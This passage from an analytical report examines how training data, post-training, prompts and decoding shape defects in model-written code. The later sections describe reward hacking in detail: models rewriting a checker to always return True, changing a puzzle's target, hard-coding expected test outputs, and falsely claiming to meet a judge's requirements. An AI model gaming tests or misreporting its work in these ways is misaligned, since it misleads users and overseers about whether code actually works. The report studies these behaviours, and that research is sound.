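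- **The checkers.** Some rules have far more chances to fire than others. A rule about indentation can fire on every line, while a rule about missing default cases needs a `switch` statement. Indentation alone accounted for more than half of all the violations in both human and model code.

Two groups of programmers who had never seen each other's work would probably show a similar correlation. A second set of human solutions could test this. If people matched each other as closely as the models matched people, the correlation would be very weak evidence of copying.

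Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. The human solutions averaged 19.4 violations overall, but no topic average is above 7. Falcon's counts equal the human counts in three of the nine implementation smell categories, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

*Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* also describes a study that did examine training data. In 2022 Siddiq and colleagues trained small models on three code datasets and found that the most common smells in the datasets were also the most common in the models' output. They did not test the correlation statistically or vary the number of smells while keeping the rest of the data the same. Later work has removed smells from fine-tuning data, which comes much closer to testing whether smells in the data cause smells in the output.

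### Why models had more smells than people

A correlation does not explain why the models' code had more smells than the human baseline. The models averaged 27.6 to 35.8 violations per solution, 42% to 85% more than the human solutions.

Two rules account for most of the excess. About 78% of it comes from indentation. A model that indents by a different number of spaces than the checker expects can produce dozens of violations in a single program, even though the difference is harmless. Another 8% comes from a rule about unused classes, which flagged about one violation per model solution and none in the human solutions. In an exercise with a single class, no other class could use it, so the rule should have flagged the human solutions too. The checker may have processed the two sets of files differently.

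The choice of baseline could explain part of the remaining gap. Textbook solutions and highly rated answers are probably tidier than the average code in a training corpus, so a model that imitated average code perfectly would look worse than this baseline. Post-training that favoured longer answers could produce the same gap, and these counts don't separate the two explanations.

The study offers almost no evidence about swallowed errors. The checkers found one empty exception handler in the 1,000 human solutions and an average of 1.5 in each model's 1,000. The tasks were mostly small exercises with little that could fail.

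### Settings that can look like an effect of training

The same model can write more or fewer smells depending on how people use it. To study this, Velasco, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *How Propense Are Large Language Models at Producing Code Smells?*, introduced a "propensity" score. They take human code that contains a smell and calculate the probability that the model assigns to each token of the smelly part, given everything before it. The score is the average:

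score = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

They treat a score of 0.5 or more as a sign that the model is likely to write the smell. Catching overly broad exceptions, as the log-file function at the start of this report does, had one of the highest scores, at 0.80 for CodeLlama-7B and 0.77 for Mistral-7B.

The score measures how predictable the smelly code is once a person has written everything before it, so it does not mean that the models write such handlers 80% of the time. `Exception` is easy to guess after `except`. Also, five tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have only a 33% chance of all appearing together. Comparing the score with that of a narrower handler in the same place would be more informative. Velasco and colleagues suspect that the smells come from public training code, but say that confirming this would take a separate study.

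In a later paper, Velasco, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Perspective on Measuring, Explaining and Mitigating Smells in LLM-Generated Code*, used the score to estimate the effects of four factors. The effect of a factor is the average score when researchers set it to one value, minus the average score when they set it to another. These are some of the larger effects:

| Factor | What they compared | Example of the change in score |
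|---|---|---|
| Decoding (how the program picks each token) | Always taking the likeliest token, against five other methods | Trailing spaces: up 0.15 to 0.28 |
| Model size | Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 billion weights, against versions with up to 7 billion | Overlong lines: up 0.12 to 0.30 |
| Architecture (the design of the network) | CodeLlama-7B, against three other models with about 7 billion weights | Raising a new error without linking it to the original: down 0.17 to 0.39 |
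| Prompt | Code alone, against three prompts with instructions | Raising an overly broad exception: down 0.05 to 0.15 |

The prompt results are the most useful here because the model's weights stay the same, so training cannot explain the change. In a follow-up test with 500 examples of each smell, an instruction to avoid certain smells lowered CodeLlama's median score from 0.52 to 0.23 for unused imports and from 0.80 to 0.67 for raising overly broad exceptions. Two coding products with different hidden prompts could differ by similar amounts even if they ran the same model.

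The architecture result is harder to interpret. Velasco and colleagues compared CodeLlama, Mistral, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2, which come from different developers and differ in training data as well as design. The effect they attribute to architecture could therefore come from the data. Similarly, when someone compares two companies' models and credits the difference to training, it could come from architecture.

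They conclude that model size matters little, which was true for most smells. But for four kinds of smell, the largest model scored at least 0.3 higher than the smallest, which is about as large as many of the differences between architectures. Larger models may be better at predicting human code, including its smells.

The decoding estimate has a different weakness. The researchers adjusted for features of the code, such as its length and nesting, because these also affect the score. But they note that decoding methods change both. If a method adds smells by making programs longer, adjusting for length removes part of the effect they wanted to measure.

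A defect rate therefore depends on the prompt and decoding method as well as on the data *P* and the post-training *Q*. Comparing two models can reveal an effect of training only if both run with the same settings, and repeating the comparison under several settings is safer. Al-Kaswan and colleagues used one sampling method for all their generated code, so the excess of bugs over fixes might be larger or smaller with a different method.

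### What the wider literature has controlled for

These problems are common in research on training data. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 papers on the quality of training data and of model-written code. Of these, 67 connected a particular problem in the data with a particular problem in the output. Some of those connections came from experiments, but others were the researchers' explanations for what they saw.

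Few of the studies changed one property of the data while keeping the model and its settings the same. Developers often change the data, the model and the training method together, and outsiders cannot separate the effects afterwards if the corpus is closed. He et al. therefore treat most of the connections as associations.

A project called DataRecipe completely redesigned a training set, which improved every model its developers tested. When they applied two of the corrections separately, the results varied between models and the overall changes were not statistically significant. The complete redesign may work because its parts help each other, or because of some part they did not test alone, so its success does not show which faults in the data mattered.

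Some experiments are better controlled, but they mostly test whether code runs correctly. In one, researchers removed code that failed to compile from the training data and kept the rest of the data, the model design and the amount of training fixed. The resulting model wrote correct code more often. In another, cleaning syntax errors out of the training data lowered the share of the model's programs that were invalid from 7.13% to 6.68%. This is evidence that faults in training data can cause faults in output, although the second effect was small.

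There is much less evidence for the defects discussed in this report. He and colleagues counted 101 links between data problems and output problems, 61 of which concern correctness. On maintainability, the category closest to over-engineering, only one paper connects faults in training code with the same kind of fault in output. That paper measured code smells in model-written code and suggested uncurated public code as an explanation, but did not test that explanation.

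Two papers deal with robustness, which includes exception handling. One compared model code with human code and suggested that models had learned their input checks from training data. The other removed empty exception handlers from training data, which is close to the experiment needed to test whether swallowed errors come from that data. But it removed them along with other faulty and irrelevant examples, and it measured how well the model's unit tests covered edge cases and found bugs, not whether the model wrote fewer empty handlers.

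## What does comparing a base model with its post-trained version show?

Researchers can also look for the point in training at which a defect appears. The simplest way is to have a base model and its post-trained version write code for the same tasks, then use the same detector to count the defects in both sets of code. The detector could be a program that flags handlers that catch every exception and carry on.

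The base model and its post-trained version share the next-token training data *P*, so differences in *P* cannot explain a gap between their defect rates. But the base model has had no post-training, so the gap between D(*P*, *Q*) and D(*P*, none) is the effect of everything in *Q*. The pressure account concerns only the rewards, while *Q* also includes the example answers and the chat format.

### What each result would suggest

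| Result | Simplest reading | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| The defect is about equally common in both | The model learned it from next-token training | Post-training removed one form of the defect and added another |
| The defect is common only after post-training | Post-training created it | The model copied it from example answers, or the base model rarely wrote programs in which it could occur |
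| The defect is rarer after post-training | Post-training corrected it | The base model misread the tasks or rambled, and the detector counted the debris |

A defect that appears only after post-training fits the pressure account, but it could also be a habit learned in pretraining that reinforcement learning brought out, or a by-product of longer programs. Suppose that across 100 programs, the base model writes 20 exception handlers, 10 of which swallow errors, while the post-trained model writes 60, 24 of which swallow errors. If each of those faulty handlers is in a different program, the share of programs that swallow errors rises from 10% to 24%, but the share of handlers that do so falls from 50% to 40%. In this example, post-training made the model handle errors more often and slightly better, but users would still encounter more swallowed errors.

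Equal defect rates can mislead too. A base model might write empty error handlers like those in old tutorials, while the post-trained version writes fallbacks that return invented values. A detector that classifies both as "swallowed error" would report no change, so it helps to count them separately.

### Why a base model is hard to test

A base model continues text. Given "Write a function that loads a price list", it may write the function, or it may write more exercises, as if the sentence came from a homework sheet. Researchers usually get code out of it by supplying the start of a file or by putting a few solved examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting). The post-trained model normally receives a request in a chat format, with special markers around each turn. If each model gets the prompt that suits it, the comparison varies both the prompt and the training.

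Formatting alone can greatly change a measured score. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that continued a model's training on instruction data in several formats. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 49.4% with plain text, 46.0% with a chat layout written in ordinary text, and 0% with the special chat markers. In the last case the model could still do the arithmetic, but it had started to emit the markers in its answers, and the scoring program couldn't read answers that contained them.

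Few-shot examples cause a different problem, because the model imitates them. The base model will probably write more blanket exception handlers if one of three examples wraps a file read in one, and fewer if none of the examples handles errors. A researcher can test for this by swapping in another set of examples and by giving both models the same set.

The outputs also differ in length. A base model often goes on to write a second function after the requested one. A post-trained model may add an explanation, a usage example or a block of input checks. Cutting both outputs at the end of the requested function makes the counts more comparable, but it also discards any unnecessary code that the model put outside the function.

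Finally, the two models solve different numbers of tasks. A program that misunderstands its task may never reach the point where error handling matters.

### Three partial remedies

Giving both models the same unfinished code, with no chat format, removes the difference in prompts. The prompt might contain a function's name, its arguments and a comment on what it should do. Leaving out the chat format favours the base model, since the post-trained model has learned to expect requests in that form. A careful study would therefore also test the post-trained model in chat format, which is how people use it. If its defect rate is much higher there, the chat format contributes to the defects.

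Another remedy is to score paired continuations instead of letting the models write freely. Take this unfinished function:

```python
def load_price(path):
    try:
        return float(open(path).read())
    except (OSError, ValueError):
        log.error("cannot read price from %s", path)
```

The next line could be `raise`, which passes the failure on, or `return 0.0`, which invents a price. The researcher computes the odds of the defective line in each model:

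odds = P(`return 0.0`) / P(`raise`)

Suppose the base model gives the defective line a probability of 0.15 and the clean line 0.30, so the odds of the defective line over the clean one are 0.5. If the post-trained model gives them 0.30 and 0.10, the odds are 3, six times as high. A line's length and general familiarity distorted the scores in the bug-and-fix study by Al-Kaswan and colleagues. Here both models score the same two lines, so those effects largely cancel out in the comparison.

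The score compares only the endings the researcher chose, so it leaves out others such as `return None`, which had a probability of up to 0.55 in the base model. It also doesn't measure how often each model would have written a `try` block. A second score, taken at the line where the `try` begins, would partly measure this.

The remaining remedy is to compare the models only on tasks that both solve. This removes programs that misunderstood the task, but it introduces selection bias. Suppose there are 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones:

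| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Swallowed errors on easy tasks | 5% | 5% |
| Swallowed errors on hard tasks | 10% | 40% |
| Rate over all 200 tasks | 7.5% | 22.5% |
| Rate over tasks both solve (100 easy, 10 hard) | 5.5% | 8.2% |

The true gap is 15 percentage points, but the restricted comparison shows less than three. It excludes the hard tasks, where the pressure account predicts the biggest effect because hiding a failure is most useful where the model often makes mistakes.

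The filter may also keep defective programs that pass the tests and discard programs that reveal their failure by stopping with an error. It is better to publish the rates for all tasks alongside the rates for tasks both models solved, and to break both down by difficulty.

### The instruction-tuning tax

The largest recent comparison of this type mostly measures whether the code works. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, tested four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and three of DeepSeek-Coder, each in its base version and the developer's instruction-tuned ("instruct") version. In infilling tasks, the model sees the code before and after a gap and writes the missing part. In completion tasks, it sees the start of a function or class, with comments describing what to write, and continues it. Chang and colleagues chose these tasks because neither needs a chat format.

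These are the percentages solved by four of the seven pairs, with the base model first:

| Benchmark | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B | DeepSeek 6.7B | DeepSeek 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Infilling | 71.0 → 61.9 | 73.0 → 70.3 | 67.8 → 47.0 | 68.0 → 70.6 |
| SAFIM (infilling) | 48.0 → 46.4 | 69.7 → 57.4 | 60.3 → 23.6 | 64.3 → 11.0 |
| ClassEval (infilling) | 79.9 → 74.9 | 84.2 → 80.1 | 78.3 → 77.5 | 79.9 → 79.5 |
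| BigCodeBench (completion) | 39.7 → 46.5 | 54.6 → 59.9 | 38.5 → 41.1 | 47.0 → 49.4 |
| ClassEval (completion) | 35.9 → 58.3 | 54.8 → 59.6 | 47.5 → 57.8 | 56.6 → 60.4 |

Across seven pairs, the instruct model did worse than its base model in 18 of 21 infilling comparisons and better in all 14 completion comparisons. Chang and colleagues call the loss on infilling the "instruction-tuning tax".

Part of the tax may come from the format of the answers. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter instruct model could probably still write a missing block of code, since it solved more completion tasks than its base model, but it probably often answered the infilling prompt with something other than the missing piece. The ClassEval infilling test also counts a line as correct only if it matches the original exactly, so an equivalent line in another style fails.

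Some of the published figures disagree, perhaps also because two analyses trimmed the models' outputs differently. On HumanEval Infilling, DeepSeek's 1.3-billion-parameter base model scores 62.0% and its instruct version 24.1%, a difference of about 390 problems. But in the paired counts for the same benchmark, the instruct model alone solved 103 problems and the base model alone solved 48, which puts the instruct model 55 problems ahead. The figures for the 6.7-billion pair conflict in the same way.

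The paired counts also show that the "both solved" filter can discard most of the data. Of SAFIM's 17,720 tasks, the 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek base model solved 9,744 that its instruct version failed, and both models solved only about 9% of the tasks. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen pair, both models solved about 54%.

Chang and colleagues come closest to the defects discussed in this report when they examine failures. In samples of 50 failures, two of them sorted the mid-sized models' mistakes into categories, one of which was extra or redundant code. Shares of failures are hard to compare when the number of failures changes, but multiplying each share by the model's failure rate gives a rough share of all tasks:

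| Failed with extra or redundant code | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, SAFIM | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen 7B, ClassEval completion | 4% | 20% |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, SAFIM | 4% | 44% |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, ClassEval completion | 18% | 41% |

An automatic check of all outputs found a similar pattern for DeepSeek. About 1% of the base models' infilling outputs contained a line that looked like a new function or class declaration, compared with 13% to 17% for the instruct models. On completion tasks, though, the smallest DeepSeek model's rate fell from 19% to 9% after instruction tuning.

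This is some evidence that instruction tuning makes models write more than the task needs, but only weak evidence that it makes them over-engineer. In one example that does look like over-engineering, an instruct model added unrequested conditional branches and broke the program. But the category also includes cases where a model fills the gap correctly and then fails to stop writing. The researchers read only failures, so they would have missed most over-engineered code, which usually works. They also did not count swallowed errors or special-cased tests.

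### The same base with different fine-tuning

Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model themselves so that they would know the tuning data. They started from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model and followed the public recipe of an older model called Magicoder. The recipe uses 75,000 examples built around real code snippets, then 110,000 examples whose instructions a model had made progressively harder. Other models wrote most of both sets. The researchers saved 12 checkpoints during training.

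Completion scores rose from 35.9% to 59.3% on ClassEval but fell from 39.7% to 27.9% on BigCodeBench. Infilling scores fell slightly on average. The reported average completion gain of 6.9% in the first phase is calculated from a base average of 43.0, but the study's two base scores average 37.8, which would make the gain about 21%. Neither average gain is very informative when one benchmark rises and the other falls.

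The fall on BigCodeBench is the most useful result here because Qwen's own instruct version of the same base model rose to 46.5% on that benchmark. Two kinds of post-training moved the same model in opposite directions, so a gap between a base model and its post-trained version is evidence about one post-training recipe and may not generalize to others.

The experiment also suggests a way around the prompt problem. After training on only 5% of the first dataset, or about 3,750 examples, the model solved 81.7% of HumanEval's short programming problems when asked in chat form, as well as most later checkpoints did. Researchers could therefore train a base model on a similarly small amount of instruction data and then prompt both models in the same way. They would have to check the examples for the defect first, since even a few examples can teach a style.

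Chang and colleagues treat the instruct models as products of supervised fine-tuning, and their own training run used only that method, so none of this tests reinforcement learning. If an instruct model writes needless code, it may have learned to do so from the example answers.

### Two base checkpoints of Trinity Large

So far, this report has treated the base model as showing what a model learns from ordinary text and code, but mid-training often adds other material. Arcee AI released two checkpoints of its 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large that show the difference. The launch post, *Trinity Large*, claims that most "base" releases have some instruction data "baked in" and presents TrueBase as an exception.

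| | TrueBase | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 10 trillion | 17 trillion |
| Learning-rate annealing | No | Yes |
| Extension to long inputs | No | Yes |
| Instruction data, according to its card | None | None |
| MBPP+ (short Python problems, three examples in the prompt) | 81.0% | 88.6% |

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and annealing lowers it towards the end of training so that the model settles. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, the model card for the earlier checkpoint, recommends that checkpoint for studying what models learn "from pretraining data alone".

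The later checkpoint, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base*, was probably trained on some instruction-style data, although its model card lists none. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) states that the long-input stage included such data, covering mathematics, code and FLAN, a collection of tasks rewritten as instructions. The card seems less reliable than the report because it gives the model an extended context of 512,000 tokens but lists "no extended-context tuning" among its limitations, which suggests that someone copied parts of it from the TrueBase card.

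TrueBase has a different impurity, which comes from synthetic data. DatologyAI, which prepared the training data for Trinity Large, generated more than eight trillion tokens of synthetic text for it, including about 800 billion tokens of code. It selected good code files and had models rephrase and "enhance" them. It also had models rewrite web pages, some as questions and answers. Sirovatka and colleagues do not say how much synthetic data each phase used, but they describe the phases as the same mixture with more mathematics and code later. TrueBase has therefore very likely trained on model-written code, even if it never saw a dataset labelled as instructions. A model asked to enhance a file might well add exception handlers.

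If Base's code swallowed more errors than TrueBase's, the cause could be the extra seven trillion training tokens, the larger share of code, the annealing or the instruction-style data. The step from Base to the chat model, Trinity-Large-Preview, also combines several changes. Arcee fine-tuned Base on examples that included recorded coding-agent sessions, with edits and test results, and then ran a short stage of reinforcement learning. It released no checkpoint from between the two stages.

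TrueBase was built for inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, so researchers can compare it with the other two on short functions but not on long agent sessions.

### What Olmo 3's base model has trained on

Ai2's Olmo 3 can be examined much more closely because it is fully open. The model called "Olmo 3 Base" has already been through three training stages: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-training on 100 billion, and a long-input stage of 50 billion for the 7-billion model or 100 billion for the 32-billion model.

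Ettinger and colleagues deliberately kept chat examples and question-and-answer sets out of pretraining. Code made up 6.9% of the pretraining data, all of it from GitHub. The web pages run up to December 2024, so some of them surely contain text that models wrote, but the developers did not add any on purpose.

Mid-training is very different:

| Material in the 100-billion-token mix | Share |
|---|---|
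| Web pages and academic documents | 32.4% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9% |
| Code from GitHub | 10.0% |
| Python rewritten by a model | 10.0% |
| Reasoning text written by models | 8.3% |
| Instruction data | 6.1% |

Ettinger and colleagues label about 57% of this mix as synthetic. The rewritten Python is the part that matters most for the defects in this report. The developers took Python files from a public collection, dropped those with syntax errors or poor results from an automatic style checker, and had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct rewrite the rest twice, once to follow style guides and once to make the code more efficient. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct is one of the post-trained models that Chang and colleagues tested. If it had learned to add needless checks during its post-training, Olmo 3's base model could have picked up the same habit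 from the rewritten files, before any post-training of its own.

Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote some of the reasoning text while working on tasks such as debugging a program. The instruction data included examples that Ai2 had used to fine-tune an earlier model.

Mid-training used less than 2% of the 7-billion-parameter model's training tokens, but raised its average score on a group of coding benchmarks from 19.8 to 31.9. In a test on an earlier version of the mid-training data, Ettinger and colleagues removed the instruction and reasoning data while keeping the number of tokens the same. The coding score fell from 24.4 to 23.3 and the mathematics score from 48.7 to 43.1. The test shows that such data changes what a base model can do. Researchers could use the same pair of models to count defects, which the test did not measure.

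The long-input stage then repeats much of the same material, since about two-thirds of its tokens come from the mid-training mix. A defect in "Olmo 3 Base" may therefore come from a later stage rather than from pretraining. The checkpoint from the end of pretraining is a better record of what the model learned from human code.

### Which checkpoints to compare

Olmo 3's post-training has three steps as well, at least for the "Think" models, which reason at length before they answer. Between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning comes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints narrows down what could have changed the defect rate:

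| Checkpoints | What changes between them |
|---|---|
| Trinity TrueBase → Base | Seven trillion more tokens, a shift towards code, annealing, long inputs |
| Olmo 3 after pretraining → after mid-training | Instruction data, reasoning text, rewritten Python, other changes in the mix, annealing |
| Olmo 3 Base → Think SFT | Imitation of other models' answers, with many of the code answers filtered by tests |
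| Think SFT → Think DPO | Preference for a strong model's answers over a weak model's |
| Think DPO → final Think | Reinforcement learning with tests, other automatic checks and model judges |
| Olmo 3 Base → RL-Zero Code | Reinforcement learning on code alone, without fine-tuning first |

These steps do not fully separate imitation from pressure. For a large part of the fine-tuning data, Ettinger and colleagues had the reasoning model QwQ-32B write up to 16 answers to each Python problem and kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. The model being trained only imitates these answers, but if hiding a failure helped some of them pass, this step could make that defect more common without any reinforcement learning.

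The DPO step could also teach the model a habit that no test rewards. The preferred answers came from a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, and the rejected ones came from a version with 0.6 billion. If the larger model tends to write more checks and fallbacks, training would favour them even where they serve no purpose.

The best pair for testing the pressure account is the DPO checkpoint and the final model at the 7-billion-parameter size. They score almost the same on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style problems (75.1% and 75.2%), and take the same chat prompts, which removes most of the confounding from format and success rate. About a fifth of the reinforcement learning problems were coding problems, and Ettinger and colleagues tried both a reward equal to the share of tests passed and one that required every test to pass. Hiding a failure is rewarded more often under partial credit,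 so anyone who finds more swallowed errors in the final model should check which reward was used to train it.

Ai2 made the RL-Zero models by running reinforcement learning directly on the 7-billion-parameter base model, once with coding problems and once with mathematics. If swallowed errors rise in both versions, the rewards for code cannot be the whole explanation. A rise in the coding version alone would be much stronger evidence that the rewards for code were responsible.

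A small gap between stages may reflect only chance differences between training runs. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues ran mid-training twice with different random seeds, and the two resulting models scored 38.4 and 39.3 on the coding benchmarks. Counting defects in code from both models would show how much the defect rate varies when only the seed changes. A gap between stages that is no larger than that variation should not be attributed to either stage.

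## How can one training stage bring out what another planted?

Comparing two checkpoints measures what a training stage did to one particular model. The same stage might have done much less to a model with a different history. Suppose researchers train four models. Two learn from the original data and two from data with most of the swallowed errors filtered out, and one model of each pair also goes through reinforcement learning (RL). The researchers then measure what share of each model's programs swallow errors. These numbers are invented:

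| | Without RL | With RL | Added by RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Filtered data | 4% | 8% | 4 points |
| Added by the original data | 6 points | 22 points | |

RL adds 20 points in one row and 4 in the other, so there is no single answer to how much of the defect RL causes. The same is true of the data, which adds 6 points in one column and 22 in the other. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one training stage depends on what another stage did. If the two effects simply added up, the model with both would swallow errors in 4 + 6 + 4 = 14% of its programs. The actual rate is 30%, and the extra 16 points appear only when both causes are present.

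People who want one number for each cause can average its effect over both orders in which the causes can be introduced. Going from the best model (4%) to the worst (30%) adds 26 percentage points. If the data changes first, it adds 6 points and RL then adds 20. If RL comes first, it adds 4 and the data then adds 22. The averages are 14 points for the data and 12 for RL, which game theorists call Shapley values.

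Splitting the 16 shared points equally between the two causes is a convention, because no measurement supports that choice over another. Someone could assign all 16 to RL, since the rate was only 10% before RL, or all 16 to the data, since RL did little harm without that data. The averages also don't predict what a fix would achieve. Filtering the data while keeping RL removes 22 points, not the average of 14, and dropping RL while keeping the data removes 20, not the average of 12.

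Whether there is an interaction can depend on whether we measure RL's effect as a ratio or as a difference in percentage points. If the filtered model had gone from 4% to 12%, RL would have tripled the rate in both rows, so there would be no interaction in the ratios. But RL would still have added 20 points in one row and 8 in the other, and users would notice that difference.

*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) develops ways to estimate how a model would have behaved if a training stage had been different. It cautions against treating the results as definitive evidence of fault, because a single stage may reflect many earlier choices about data and labelling.

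### A coding task with two ways to pass

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest real example of an interaction. It studies reward hacking, which means earning the training reward without doing the task the reward stands for. It measures this with a task in which a computer can check separately whether the tests pass and whether the model solved the problem.

The task is based on the Countdown numbers game. The model gets a few numbers and has to reach a target by combining them with basic arithmetic, using each exactly once. One file contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and a second contains the function that checks the answer. The model returns both files, so it can cheat by editing either. In training, the model is rewarded if the returned check passes, with a small additional reward for correct formatting. The researchers separately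 test the answer against the original numbers and target, and never use that result in training. If the returned check passes but the answer is wrong, the model has cheated.

Eight small models went through RL, most of them already trained by their developers to follow instructions. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The others got better at the actual game, even though cheating would have earned the same reward.

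The researchers then tried a common recipe, in which supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a stronger model's answers comes before RL:

1. They collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini. When it couldn't find a solution, o4-mini sometimes cheated, for example by making the check always return `True`.
2. They kept the 15,599 answers that passed the check, as many developers would. The cheating answers passed too, and made up about 1.2% of the set, or fewer than 200 examples.
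3. They fine-tuned the models on this set. Afterwards the models still hardly ever cheated.
4. They ran the same kind of RL as before.

Most of the models that had resisted cheating now learned it to some degree. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96.3% of problems when the researchers always took its most likely token, and on 85.0% when they sampled more randomly. Qwen3-8B reached a similar level. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero. The researchers can't say why Llama 3.1 8B resisted, but suggest its earlier training may have differed.

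For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they also removed the cheating answers before fine-tuning and repeated the RL. This completes a two-by-two table of cheating rates:

| Fine-tuning answers | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Without cheating | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| 1.2% cheating | Near 0 | 96% |

Almost all of the effect comes from the interaction between the examples and RL. The averaged split would assign 48 points to each, although removing either one eliminates nearly all the cheating.

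Cheating also fell, to below 20%, when the researchers kept the contaminated examples but penalized each detected cheat in the reward. By this report's definition, imitation and pressure are therefore both causes of this model's cheating. However, the model imitated example answers, not code from pretraining.

### How much cheating the examples contained

To test whether the share of cheating examples matters, Khalifa and colleagues built sets of 2,000 examples each, in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. They fine-tuned three small models on each set and then ran RL.

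More contamination generally led models to cheat earlier. Llama 3.2 3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time whichever set it had trained on. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the 5% set, and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. Both reached roughly 45% to 52% with the other two sets.

The 5% set contained 100 cheats, fewer than the original set of 15,599 answers did. Yet Llama 3.2 3B cheated far more after training on the 5% set, which suggests that the proportion of cheats matters more than the number. But the smaller set also gave the model much less practice at solving the game honestly, and that could explain the difference too.

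Oddly, Qwen2.5-3B learned to cheat about 60% of the time from RL alone, but levelled off at only 19% after fine-tuning on examples of which 5% were cheats. The honest 95% may have taught it to solve more problems, leaving less to gain from cheating. These runs included no fine-tuning set without cheats, which would have helped test that explanation.

### What the form of cheating reveals

The two routes also led to different kinds of cheating. One example problem gave the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target 57. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat from RL alone, changed the target to 175, which it could reach with 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. It changed the target every time it cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's answers, almost always replaced the checking function with one that returns `True`, as o4-mini had done.

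The form of a defect may therefore be a clue to where a model learned it. If a model's fallbacks resemble those in its fine-tuning examples, down to the wording of the comments, that would suggest it learned them by imitation, even if RL made them common. But Khalifa and colleagues compared models of different sizes, so some of the difference may come from the models themselves rather than from how they learned the behavior.

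The habit also spread to ordinary programming, as code that special-cased the tests. The researchers gave three models the short problems in HumanEval and showed them up to three of each problem's tests. After both stages of training, Qwen3-8B answered a problem about summing squares with code that returned the expected totals for two specific inputs, 6 for `[1, 2, 3]` and 14 for `[1, 4, 9]`, and returned 0 for any other input.

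Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a model judge classed as cheating rose from 4% after fine-tuning to 41% after RL for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 3% to 17% for Qwen3-8B. The judge agreed with human labels on only 75% to 96% of solutions, depending on the model, so the exact figures are uncertain. The prompt also told the models that they would be rewarded only if the tests passed, which ordinary users don't say. On harder LeetCode problems, the final rates were 10% to 14%.

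### How reinforcement learning finds a rare habit

RL can only reward what a model tries. Khalifa and colleagues used a method called GRPO, with eight attempts at each problem. In its standard form, it subtracts the average reward of the eight from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary:

push = (reward − average) / standard deviation

A positive push makes an attempt's tokens more probable. Suppose a passing attempt earns 1 and a failing one 0:

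| Attempts that pass, including one cheat | Push for the cheat |
|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 |

RL reinforces the cheat seven times as strongly on a problem where all the honest attempts fail as on one where nearly all of them pass. Like the handler in the sales-report example, the cheat is reinforced most where the model is weak. If none of the eight attempts is a cheat, RL cannot reward cheating, which may be why six of the eight models never learned it from RL alone. The fine-tuning examples in *Countdown-Code* may have made cheating just common enough to appear among the attempts, where RL could reinforce it.

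*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, also concludes that a model exploits an error in the grader only if earlier training has made the model likely to produce the output that triggers the error.

Controlled experiments on useful skills show a similar dependence. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained very small models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic stories, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. They varied the share of pretraining data that used a second kind of story and kept the RL the same. At 0% or 0.1%, RL failed to teach the models to solve harder problems in the second setting. At 1%, it succeeded even on the hardest ones, although the pretraining examples from that setting were all very simple. There is no reason to expect the same threshold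 for swallowed errors, but blanket exception handlers are common enough in public code that a model will very likely produce some during RL.

RL can also strengthen one habit from pretraining over others. *Echo Chamber* (2025) pretrained models on known mixtures of mathematics data with solutions in different formats. RL quickly made the models use one format and largely drop the others. A follow-up, *Select and Improve* (2026), found that models can instead learn during RL which strategies from the pretraining data to use for each type of problem. It also notes that when one format becomes dominant, it may not be the one that performs best. If the same is true of error handling, RL could make one style from the pretraining data more common even if it isn't the best way to pass tests.

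RL can also strengthen a habit that a model picked up by imitating answers written to please a judge. *OPD Before RL* (2026) trained models to answer science questions, with another model scoring each answer against a list of requirements. One model first imitated answers that a teacher had written to satisfy the list. During RL, this model increasingly just claimed to have met the requirements, and after 600 steps a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for such language. A second model began with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher gives feedback on the student's own answers. After the same RL, the search flagged only 1.7% of its answers.

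The researchers then told the judge to rescore the flagged answers and give no credit for mere claims. The first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the second's barely changed. This resembles one proposed cause of over-engineering, in which judges reward code for looking thorough.

### Documents that describe cheating without showing it

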